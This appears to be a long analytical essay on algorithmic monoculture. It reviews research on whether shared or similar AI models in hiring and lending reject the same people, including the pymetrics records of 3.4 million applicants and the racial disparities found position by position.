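Researchers also have trouble assembling the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a study of one employer can't show what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere. Sending fictitious applications to many employers shows the outcomes but not the role algorithms played in them, and an audit of a vendor's software doesn't show its effects on real applicants. To follow the same people across employers, Bommasani and colleagues needed a vendor's records, which they received under a non-disclosure agreement.

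Some of this may improve. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, calls for technology providers to be more transparent and for financial firms to keep mapping which suppliers they depend on. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the AI Consortium, a forum of UK regulators and firms, planned a report for later in 2026 on risks including reliance on a small number of model providers. A map of suppliers would help most if it showed which decisions each model affects as well as who pays whom.

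### A better ranking can produce worse hires

Firms have a reason to use the same system because it may be more accurate than their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this sensible choice can still leave all of them worse off. They compare it to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, who always accepts. A firm can make its own ranking or use one from a vendor. Every ranking contains random errors, but the vendor's is more accurate. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate and have independent errors. If both firms use the vendor's ranking, they get the same list with the same errors. Both firms know how accurate each method is.

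Suppose there are three candidates. Priya is excellent, and the other two are barely worth hiring, so each firm mainly wants Priya. To describe the errors, we can use the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models in the paper. It makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If d is the number of such pairs and φ (phi) measures accuracy, the probability of a ranking is proportional to:

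φ^(−d)

If φ is 2 for the firms' own rankings, each extra mistake halves a ranking's probability, and a firm's own ranking puts Priya first 57.1% of the time. With φ at 2.15, the vendor's ranking puts her first 59.5% of the time.

If each firm ranks candidates independently, the first to hire gets Priya 57.1% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm hires her 73.0% of the time, so one of the two hires her 88.4% of the time.

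If both firms use the vendor, the first does better and hires Priya 59.5% of the time. But when it misses her, the second firm has to take the next name on the same faulty list, so it is less likely to correct the miss than if the firms didn't share a ranking. That name is Priya's only 68.3% of the time, so one of the firms hires her 87.1% of the time overall.

Each firm is equally likely to go first. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring Priya, given the rankings it and its rival use.

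| | Rival makes its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes its own ranking** | 44.2% | 43.4% |
| **Firm uses the vendor's** | 45.8% | 43.6% |

A firm does better with the vendor's ranking whatever its rival does, so both use it. Each then has a 43.6% chance of hiring Priya, compared with 44.2% if both used their own rankings. Neither can fix this alone, because if one firm went back to its own ranking, its chance would fall to 43.4%. The combined chance is highest, at 89.2%, when only one firm uses the vendor, but the other firm would then gain slightly by using it too.

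The chance that neither firm will hire Priya rises from 11.6% to 12.9%. If the first firm mistakenly rejects her, the second is less likely to hire her because both firms use the same list.

### How far does the result go?

The trap appears only when the vendor's ranking is better by a certain amount, which in this example means putting Priya first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Below that range, one firm does better by keeping its own ranking. Above it, the better first choice makes up for losing the independent second look, and the two firms together do better by sharing.

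Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists however accurate the firms' own rankings are, provided that two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on that list, which makes an independent second look valuable. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves more good candidates behind.

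The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other standard models don't. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking one place at a time, making a fresh choice from the names left. The second name on a shared list is then as good as the first name on a new one, so sharing does no harm. The paper also gives an example, with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. Whether a shared ranking harms real employers therefore depends on the kind of errors that real rankings make, which can't be determined from theory.

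The losses in the paper's examples are often small. With three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another example, with two firms and errors that follow a bell curve, total quality falls by about 4%. The authors also construct cases where the firms would gain overall from their own rankings but lose overall from the shared one. They warn that small losses could persist unnoticed because they cause no visible failure.

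The model covers decisions with a fixed number of places, so it doesn't apply directly to the electrician's loan. Her bank doesn't have to move down a list when a rival has already accepted its first choice. Real candidates can also turn offers down, and real firms may not know how accurate a vendor's ranking is. Another section covers later theory that focuses more on what happens to applicants.

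### Cost, compliance and data

Firms have reasons besides accuracy to buy from the same vendor as everyone else. In its 2024 report, the Bank of England expected firms' use of third-party AI to keep growing as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper. Firms also named a shortage of skilled staff as one of their main constraints. In the same survey, the third-party share was highest in human resources, at 65%, and few banks have much reason to develop their own hiring software.

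Competition can add to the pressure. Consumer Reports argues that public companies use AI adoption to signal that they are innovative, and that they often reward managers for introducing AI or cutting costs rather than for improving results for customers. A manager who needs a working system this year can probably buy an existing product more quickly than build one.

Compliance can also lead deployers to a common vendor, because the vendor can spread the cost of testing over many clients. pymetrics, for example, tried to remove bias from each model and accepted the US regulator's standard for comparing selection rates between groups, so an employer that bought its product was also buying some of that work. But buying creates other compliance problems. In the Bank's 2026 survey, 54% of respondents reported difficulty applying their model-risk rules to vendors' models, according to Wraight,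 and the firms remained responsible for checking their suppliers.

Data may be the hardest of these obstacles for a small firm to overcome. An employer with ten people in a role can't supply the 50 examples that pymetrics used to train a model, and it has no database of other players comparable to the vendor's. A small lender that has made few loans to self-employed tradespeople has little evidence about which of them repay. It can buy a score based on other lenders' experience, which may well be more accurate than anything it could build. But the electrician might have turned to a small lender because the large banks refused her, and if it uses a bought score, it may judge her much as they did.

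## Do models from different makers make the same mistakes?

If a lender using a bought score turns the electrician down again, she could try one whose model comes from a different maker, but that might not help. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems sharing components, such as training data or a foundation model, will fail the same people more often.

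### The first tests

Bommasani and colleagues first looked at training data. They compared several models trained on exactly the same records with models that were each trained on their own sample from the same source. The records included German credit contracts and US census responses, and the researchers repeated the comparison with four kinds of model.

Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often, even though their error rates hardly changed. Checking each model's accuracy separately would have missed the problem. Comparing racial groups would have missed it too, because in the census data the failures were concentrated on particular individuals much more than on any group.

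There were exceptions, and the two set-ups' results became more similar as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source contain much the same information. A lender whose customers resemble everyone else's may therefore gain little independence by collecting its own records. The test also differed from the electrician's case because the models predicted different things about each person, such as whether a loan was a good risk and whether it was above a certain size. Two banks would be predicting the same thing, which could make their errors more alike.

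The results for foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some learned only from the celebrity photographs, while others started from CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers expected the models built on CLIP to fail on the same photographs as each other more often, but the models without CLIP did so more. The researchers suggest that the models without CLIP picked up quirks of the celebrity collection, which CLIP's much larger training set helped the others avoid. If so, lenders that share a foundation model could make less similar errors than lenders that all learn only from the same small dataset.

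The way developers adapted a foundation model also affected homogenization. The simplest method, probing, trains a small classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model, while fine-tuning continues training the foundation model itself. Probing produced more homogenization than fine-tuning for both images and text. The share of the model left unchanged doesn't fully explain this difference, because a third method that left 99.92% of a text model's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as full fine-tuning. Two vendors that build on the same foundation model may therefore differ more than their common origin suggests, especially if each fine-tunes it.

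### Commercial systems that failed together

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied products that companies were already selling. They used records of how systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ had performed between 2020 and 2022. They compared three systems on each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, understanding spoken commands, and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

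On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of texts, their error rates were 11%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misjudged about 0.3% of the texts, but they all misjudged 6.5%. Across the datasets, the share of cases that all three got wrong was often about half the best system's error rate. A customer whom the best system failed would therefore have had roughly an even chance of finding another that worked.

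Improvements to individual systems fixed few of the cases that every system got wrong. When one system improved, only about 10% of the cases it fixed were ones that both competitors had also failed, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. On the texts above, Amazon's system fixed 78 cases that both competitors got wrong, but it began to fail on another 78 that both competitors also got wrong.

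Human experts can be even more alike than models. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more similar to each other than the models' were. A second opinion from a person is therefore not always independent. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their failures were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists' overlap, however, did not vary significantly with skin tone.

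The study couldn't show why the commercial systems failed together, because their makers disclosed too little about how they built them. Shared components might be the reason, or some cases might be hard for any system. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the pattern only if about a quarter of the cases were around three and a half times as hard as average, which they thought was extreme. People who labelled the faces disagreed more about the ones that every system got wrong, which suggests that difficulty played a part. But all the systems also failed on some faces that people found easy.

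### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 large language models. They used data from Helm, a public leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The study also used a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair on Helm, and every pair on Hugging Face, agreed more than chance would predict.

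In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A bank that chose one of these models to avoid making the same mistakes as a rival using the other would have gained almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much various features of a pair of models contributed to this agreement. The table applies their estimates to four kinds of pair. "High accuracy" means one standard deviation above the average for that leaderboard. The Hugging Face figures hold other features constant, such as model size.

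| Pair of models | Same wrong answer, Helm | Same wrong answer, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 62% | 46% |
| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | not available | 54% |
| High accuracy, different companies | 74% | 45% |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the maker in how similar two models' mistakes were. Two very accurate models from rival companies made more similar mistakes than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, where many models are adapted from the same few originals, a shared architecture mattered more. But on both leaderboards, greater accuracy went with more similar errors. This is a problem for anyone relying on switching providers, because competing lenders all have good reason to buy the most accurate model they can.

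### Are the newest models any different?

Kim and colleagues studied models that are now old by the field's standards. In June 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reported tests of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller group of 15 used to compare makers, errors were only slightly less alike between models from different makers. On a mixture of questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a maker and 0.46 across makers. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

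Chen also found that all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The true share is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but the result suggests that comparing models two at a time can seriously understate how often they all fail together.

The form of the question also made a large difference. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the models all failed on 12.7% of them. Listing the options hides such failures because, with many models and only a few answers to choose from, one model is likely to pick correctly by luck. A loan decision has only two possible answers, so the electrician might still get a loan for the van from a lender whose model accepts her for a poor reason, but she couldn't count on it.

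Results from forecasting are less encouraging. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. However, the human range comes from earlier research, where the questions may have been easier or harder. Forecasters also tend to err in the same direction when something surprising happens, even if they think independently.

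A lower correlation between models' errors may not reduce shared mistakes by much. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% on one measure, and it rose slightly on another.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Two models may both get a question wrong because it is hard, just as two students may both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, apply this idea to the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They borrow a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and test whether models still agree more than those two factors predict.

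Much of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The method estimates a separate difficulty for every answer option, so it allows for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. If nearly every model picks the same wrong option, the method can attribute that to the question.

We can't conclude from this that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because any question they all failed looked hard. When the researchers added models from other companies, some of those questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the correlation reappeared. An analyst who studies only similar models can therefore miss their similarity.

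Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data can't settle which explanation is right. They find better evidence of monoculture on Hugging Face, where the models form two clusters that match who built the models, and what they built them from, more closely than they match subjects such as mathematics. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Anyone measuring monoculture must therefore decide in advance which kinds of agreement don't count as evidence of it.

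Whether the models or the difficulty of the case caused a shared mistake matters less to people trying to switch than to statisticians. The electrician may be a "hard case" for every scoring model because her income is uneven, and she will get no loan either way. Toups and colleagues make a similar point, adding that a case can be hard for machines and easy for people. An experienced loan officer might see at once from her order book that she can repay. The cause does matter to anyone trying to help her, though. If all the models lack a fact about her, another model won't help, but a lender that asks for the order book might.

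### Twenty firms and one job

Kim and colleagues also simulated a small job market. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score how well each of 60 real CVs fitted each of 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed its top quarter of applicants.

With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. If the firms had all used one model, 75% of applicants would have got no interviews, because every firm would have interviewed the same 25%.

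Using a variety of models helped a great deal, though much less than it would have if their decisions had been independent. Each firm rejected 75% of applicants. If those people had applied to all 20 firms, roughly three-quarters of them could have got an interview elsewhere when the firms used varied models, but none could when every firm used the same one. Whether firms used the same model mattered more than who made it. When all the firms used models from one company, or each used some company's latest model, applicants were only somewhat more likely to be rejected by every firm than when the models were chosen at random.

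But the gap between 20% and 0.3% does not measure error. Suppose a fifth of the applicants can't do the job, every model rejects them, and each model ranks the rest at random. Each capable applicant then has a 31% chance of an interview at any one firm and is almost certain to get at least one interview across 20 firms. About 20% of applicants would again get no interviews, but nearly all of them would be unable to do the job.

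The simulation's design makes this a real possibility. A third of the CVs came from general IT, a third from web development, and a third from consulting and finance. Since all the firms advertised the same job, many applicants came from a different field. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if certain CVs are clearly poor fits, but their exclusion figure does not adjust for poor fit.

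Other evidence suggests that models do recognise clear differences in merit. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presented models with pairs of CVs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate 96% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 90% of cases. If two models are each right in at least 90% of cases, they must both choose the right candidate in at least 80%. The test provides less evidence about candidates who are close in quality, where a rejection is more likely to be a mistake.

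To look for shared errors in hiring, Kim and colleagues scored 450 of the CV-job pairings by hand and subtracted these scores from the models' scores. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This suggests that models misjudge the same applicants, but it probably overstates how often. If the human scorer was too generous to a candidate, both models will appear too harsh, even if both were right. If the human's errors were as large as each model's and all the errors were unrelated, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. We don't know how large the human errors were, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the 20% is unjust. The simulation does show that a substantial group of applicants can be rejected by every firm even when firms use many different models.

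In a second simulation, each applicant could accept only one job. There were 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy. When all the firms used the same model, an applicant who applied to all 30 was only about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. With random rankings, they were about seven times as likely. Markets with several different models fell in between. Applying to more firms therefore helps less when the firms share a model. This is bad for applicants the model misjudges, but it eases Hedden and Raghavan's worry about wealthier applicants.

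The shared model had another benefit in this simulation. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get ones they wanted, because several firms competed for them. Firms did worst at hiring the best-rated applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

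### Does post-training make models agree?

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict large amounts of text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten open models, each from a different maker, before and after post-training to see which stage makes their hiring decisions alike.

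Bone and colleagues gave each of ten models a job vacancy and short profiles of two candidates, and asked which one to interview. The vacancies covered 76 occupations. For one candidate in each pair, they changed only the name, to suggest a black or white man or woman, and the graduation date, to suggest someone aged 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the order of the candidates reversed half the time. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

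Exclusion by this measure rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training. If each model were equally likely to choose either candidate, independently of the others, at least nine of the ten would reject a given candidate about 1% of the time. If all ten always agreed, the figure would be about 50%, since one of the two candidates has to lose. The post-trained models therefore agreed much more than they would by chance, but were still far from unanimous.

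Most of the increase probably comes from better judgement of qualifications. After post-training, the match between a candidate's background and the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. The correlation between two models' choices also rose by 0.377 for agreement unrelated to race, sex or age, compared with 0.092 for agreement in demographic bias. But the first kind of agreement isn't necessarily about merit. The models might all overvalue the same degree or a familiar job title, and the measures of a candidate's match leave most of the variation unexplained.

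Bias does explain why exclusion varied between demographic groups, because the researchers changed only the names and dates. After post-training, the rate ranged from 12.2% for the least excluded group to 21.7% for the most excluded. Age made the biggest difference, with an average exclusion rate of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training made models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older candidate, and eight of the ten models shifted this way. The changes for race and sex were smaller and came largely from a few models. After post-training, most models slightly favoured women, and few showed much preference by race.

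Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training widened inequality. The gap between the most and least excluded groups did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but it narrowed in relative terms. The most excluded group had almost three times the rate of the least excluded with the base models, and less than twice the rate after post-training. Either way, an older candidate who turned to another employer would often have met the same bias again.

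One maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions of its Olmo model from several points in post-training, so the researchers could compare them. The bias against older candidates roughly doubled, from 5 to 10 percentage points, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in judging qualifications. Later stages changed the age bias little. This evidence comes from one model, but *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) points to the same stage. It compared the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models' answers to open-ended questions and found that they were already very alike after supervised fine-tuning. With suitable prompts, base models produced similar answers too, so post-training may strengthen a tendency that pre-training creates.

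The exact percentages deserve little weight. The profiles were synthetic and only a few lines long, so the models couldn't weigh the details of a real CV. The models had to choose one of two candidates, and losing to one rival is much less serious than being unable to find work. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, with between 14 and 35 billion parameters, and may differ from the larger models an employer might use. Every model also received the same instructions, whereas employers would write their own.

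The exclusion rates depend heavily on the instructions. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion in different groups ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% with the base models and from 47% to 55% after post-training. Older candidates still did worse, and post-training still increased exclusion. But changing the question can move the rate from 17% to around 50%, so these figures aren't estimates of how many people real employers would shut out.

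### Can different instructions restore variety?

Two employers using the same model could reach different decisions if they gave it different instructions. Kim and colleagues tried a short prompt requesting a score based on overall fit, field and skills, and a long one that explained each criterion and what different scores meant. The scores from the two prompts were strongly correlated, so the researchers used only the long one in their main analysis. But both prompts used the same criteria. An employer that told the model to ignore formal qualifications and look for practical experience might get a ranking that differs more.

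Some evidence suggests that even closely related models can disagree. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models judged the same CVs, and their final verdicts differed on 39% of them, partly because GPT-5.1 gave higher scores than the other two. A model that gives higher scores mainly helps people who would otherwise only just fail, as a lower cut-off would.

The early image and text experiments suggest that fine-tuning could change the ranking itself, but it may have limits. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuning strengthened patterns that a model already tended to produce but failed to teach it unfamiliar ones. Bone and colleagues recommend that firms create their own post-training data instead of relying on common public datasets, but they did not test whether this would reduce exclusion. An employer's own data might also reflect its past preferences, and if other employers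 had the same preferences, their models would still agree.

Applicants can sometimes get a different answer from the same model without the employer's help. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote and reformatted CVs without changing the evidence of the candidate's ability, which reversed 29.6% of one small model's choices between candidates and 41.4% of another's. A rejected applicant might therefore do better at the next firm with a reworded CV, even if that firm uses the same model. But they wouldn't know which wording to choose, and a change could just as easily turn an acceptance into a rejection. This would be even harder for the electrician, because her bank's model scores her income, which she can't reword.

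## What happens to job applicants screened by one vendor?

Pymetrics judges job applicants on how they play online games, so applicants have nothing to reword. Its models are classifiers, simpler than language models, that turn measurements from the games into a score. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the vendor's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records show what happened when real people applied for one position after another, which researchers have only been able to simulate for language models.

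### One game session, many applications

An employer that uses pymetrics sends its applicants to the vendor's website, where they play 12 or 16 short games. The games are supposed to reveal traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and the ability to plan. In one game, players pop balloons, and their choices are used to measure how much risk they tolerate.

The position's model then scores each applicant, and a score above 0.5 earns a recommendation. The model was trained to distinguish the client's staff from random players, so a high score means that an applicant plays like the people who already have the job. At the accounting firm EY, recruiters see the results as "Highly Recommend", "Recommend" or "Do Not Recommend".

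On average, the models marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend." Employers make the final decision and can ignore the vendor's advice, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count these as rejections, which is an assumption because they couldn't see what hiring managers did next. They cite earlier research in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the people in the bottom half of a ranking.

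Twelve of the games are the same for every position, which is why pymetrics can reuse the results for 330 days. Its website tells applicants they can use their profile to apply for any job in its "ecosystem". This saves them from playing the games again, but someone who reacts slowly in early January can't replace those results until December. Until then, applying to another employer that uses pymetrics will help only if that employer's model gives less weight to speed.

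The 42 models shared between companies linked 142 pairs of employers. But very few people applied to both employers in a pair, so applicants rarely got the same score from two companies.

Most people in the study who applied more than once were assessed by different models using the same game results, and many got different answers. Some accounts of the study miss this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writes that an applicant to any two companies that use pymetrics gets the same score from both. In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, one of the study's authors, describes a monoculture in which every algorithm is identical.

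### How often did every application fail?

About 3,600 (10%) of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions got no recommendation for any of them. Among the 522 people who applied to ten, about 21 (4%) got none.

These rates are higher than they would be if each position rejected applicants independently. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people applying to four positions would have been rejected from all four, and fewer than 0.02% of those applying to ten would have been rejected from all ten. At a 50% rejection rate, the figures would still be only about 6% and 0.1%. The researchers' baseline is more careful because it uses the rejection rate of each position that people applied to. The observed rate was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

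The beta-binomial model used earlier gives a rough estimate of how strongly the decisions were correlated. For 10% of people who apply to four positions to be rejected from all four, the correlation must be 0.23 if positions reject 42% of applicants, or about 0.1 if they reject half. These correlations are between decisions, not errors, and are well below the 0.5 used as an illustration for the electrician's banks. With these values, the model predicts that between 1% and 2.5% of people who apply to ten positions would be rejected from all ten, less than the observed 4%.

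The sample of people with ten applications is small, so the true rate could be from about 2.6% to 6%. This group may also include a higher share of people whom the models score badly, since people who get a job usually stop applying.

The figures also count positions, not employers. Employers had an average of 11 positions each, so some people's four applications may have gone to a single company. Several positions could share a model, since the vendor had only 555 models for 1,746 positions. Part of the overlap may therefore come from people who applied for different jobs at the same firm, which isn't exit in the usual sense. The published rates don't separate these people from those who tried a different employer each time.

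Still, 90% of the people who applied to four positions got at least one recommendation. Applying to several positions helped people screened by one vendor, but less than it would have if the decisions had been independent.

### What if people had applied more widely?

The researchers could find out how applicants would have scored for jobs they never applied for, which is normally impossible, because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results. They asked pymetrics to run the results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. This worked for only 939 of the applicants because the company's computer systems had changed over the years.

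None of the 939 people was rejected by every model. Even the person with the fewest recommendations got 52, or about 11%. So the study found plenty of systemic rejection but no systemic exclusion, at least within this one vendor's models.

Finding no cases of systemic exclusion in a sample of 939 doesn't rule it out among all 3.4 million applicants. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or more than 10,000 people. It is probably much lower, since even the worst result in the sample was some way above zero.

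A person can't apply for every job, though. Many are too far away, in the wrong field or advertised at the wrong time. The researchers tried to identify the jobs each person might have considered. If you applied for job A, and someone else applied for both A and B, they treated B as a possibility for you. This increased the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list and counted how many people failed with every model drawn.

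Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. The true number could be higher, because two positions may use the same model, and a recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter looks at.

The figure of 25 is also an average over people with very different chances. People whom most models recommend hardly need a second application. But for the person whom only 52 of the 495 models recommended, ten models picked at random would all reject them about a third of the time. With 25 models, the chance would still be about 6%, and it would take nearly 60 to bring it below 0.1%.

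Exit therefore works in this market for people who can search widely, but the people who most need it have to search the most. Very few applicants came close to 25 applications. About 84% applied to only one position that used pymetrics, and 19 people out of 3.4 million applied to 20 or more. Many applicants presumably also applied to employers that don't use pymetrics, but the records don't cover those applications.

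A recruiter's blog post, placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]*, published on 20 June 2026, draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that the data barely support the story of people being "rejected everywhere", because so few applied widely and no one in the simulation failed with every model. The simulation result is a fair correction to some of the alarm about the study. The point about how few applied widely is weaker, because someone who applied once and was rejected never found out how other employers would have responded. The small number of people with ten rejections therefore tells us little about how many would have reached ten if they had kept applying.

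In an interview (Smith's *Q&A*, 2026), the study's co-author Sarah Bana advises job seekers to apply across different roles, industries and places, because more applications through identical systems won't produce new evaluations. She also suggests asking acquaintances for referrals, which sometimes bypass the screening. Both are sensible, but people with little time or few contacts will find them harder to follow.

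### Would separate employers have agreed less?

Some applicants are stronger than others, so we would expect employers to agree to some extent even if they screened independently. To judge whether the overlap at pymetrics was unusual, Bommasani and colleagues compared it with a market where employers didn't all use one vendor, using data from an experiment on discrimination. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies and recorded which ones led an employer to get in touch. About 24% did so within 30 days.

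The experiment didn't follow individual applicants from firm to firm, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as coming from the same person if they had the same name and matched on other traits, including sex, whether the applicant was over 40, and whether they had a two-year college degree. They then counted how often every employer ignored the same person.

| Number of applications | Ignored by every employer | Expected if decisions were independent |
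|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The differences go in both directions, and a statistical test showed no sign that the employers' decisions were related. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may therefore be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

The comparison supports little of that conclusion, because the experiment was almost certain to produce this result. Kline and colleagues wanted to measure discrimination, so they made their applicants about equally appealing in other respects. The traits that Bommasani and colleagues later used to define a person had little effect on whether employers responded. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points, being over 40 lowered it by 0.6, and a college degree made almost no difference.

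Such small differences would create almost no overlap in rejections. Applications with white names got a response 25.1% of the time, and those with Black names 23.0%. If half the applicants have a 25.1% chance with each employer and half have a 23.0% chance, 6.44% of them will hear nothing from ten employers. If everyone has the average chance, the figure is 6.39%, a difference too small to detect in any realistic sample. Real applicants vary much more than this, so some would do badly with most employers even if every employer decided independently.

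The fictitious applicants also changed between applications. Kline and colleagues gave each one a school near the job and a work history with nearby employers, so two applications from the "same" person could describe different careers. Even if all 108 companies had used identical software, it would have screened different CVs, whereas a pymetrics applicant brings the same game results to every application.

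The experiment also removed the stage that most resembles pymetrics. Some of the companies required personality tests or other assessments, and Kline and colleagues prepared the answers so that every applicant would pass. If the same real people were failing the same test at many of these companies, the experiment couldn't have detected it.

The 108 companies also had some suppliers in common. Kline and colleagues report that 83 of them used another company's platform to run their hiring websites. A platform doesn't necessarily decide who gets through, and Bommasani and colleagues think the employers using algorithms probably had different vendors. They also acknowledge other differences between the two datasets. For example, the pymetrics positions ranged from entry-level jobs to directorships and were spread around the world, and passing a screening test isn't the same as hearing from an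 employer.

We don't know how much of the overlap at pymetrics came from using one vendor, and how much would have appeared anyway because some applicants suited more jobs than others. Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. The best test would send the same real people to several vendors, or to recruiters working separately. Failing that, the vendor's own records could help, because some people apply again shortly before their game results expire, while others apply shortly after and have to play again. If the second group's results were much less consistent, that would show how much damage a single bad session can do.

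### Racial gaps that disappear in the average

Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether the models recommended some racial groups less often than others. They used the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that flags a selection process if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. They also required the gap to be too large to put down to chance, after allowing for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. They could include only the roughly 40% of applicants who had stated their race, and only positions with at least 30 such applicants.

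With all positions combined, no group fell below the 80% line. Black applicants had the lowest success rate, at 52.5%, which is 90% of the rate for white applicants. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion. But employers fill one position at a time, and US guidelines assess discrimination position by position. Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they checked each position separately.

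| Group | Recommended overall | Positions flagged | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.8% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.9% |

If the models for the flagged positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as they recommended the most successful group, about 40,800 more of those applicants' applications would have passed the screening.

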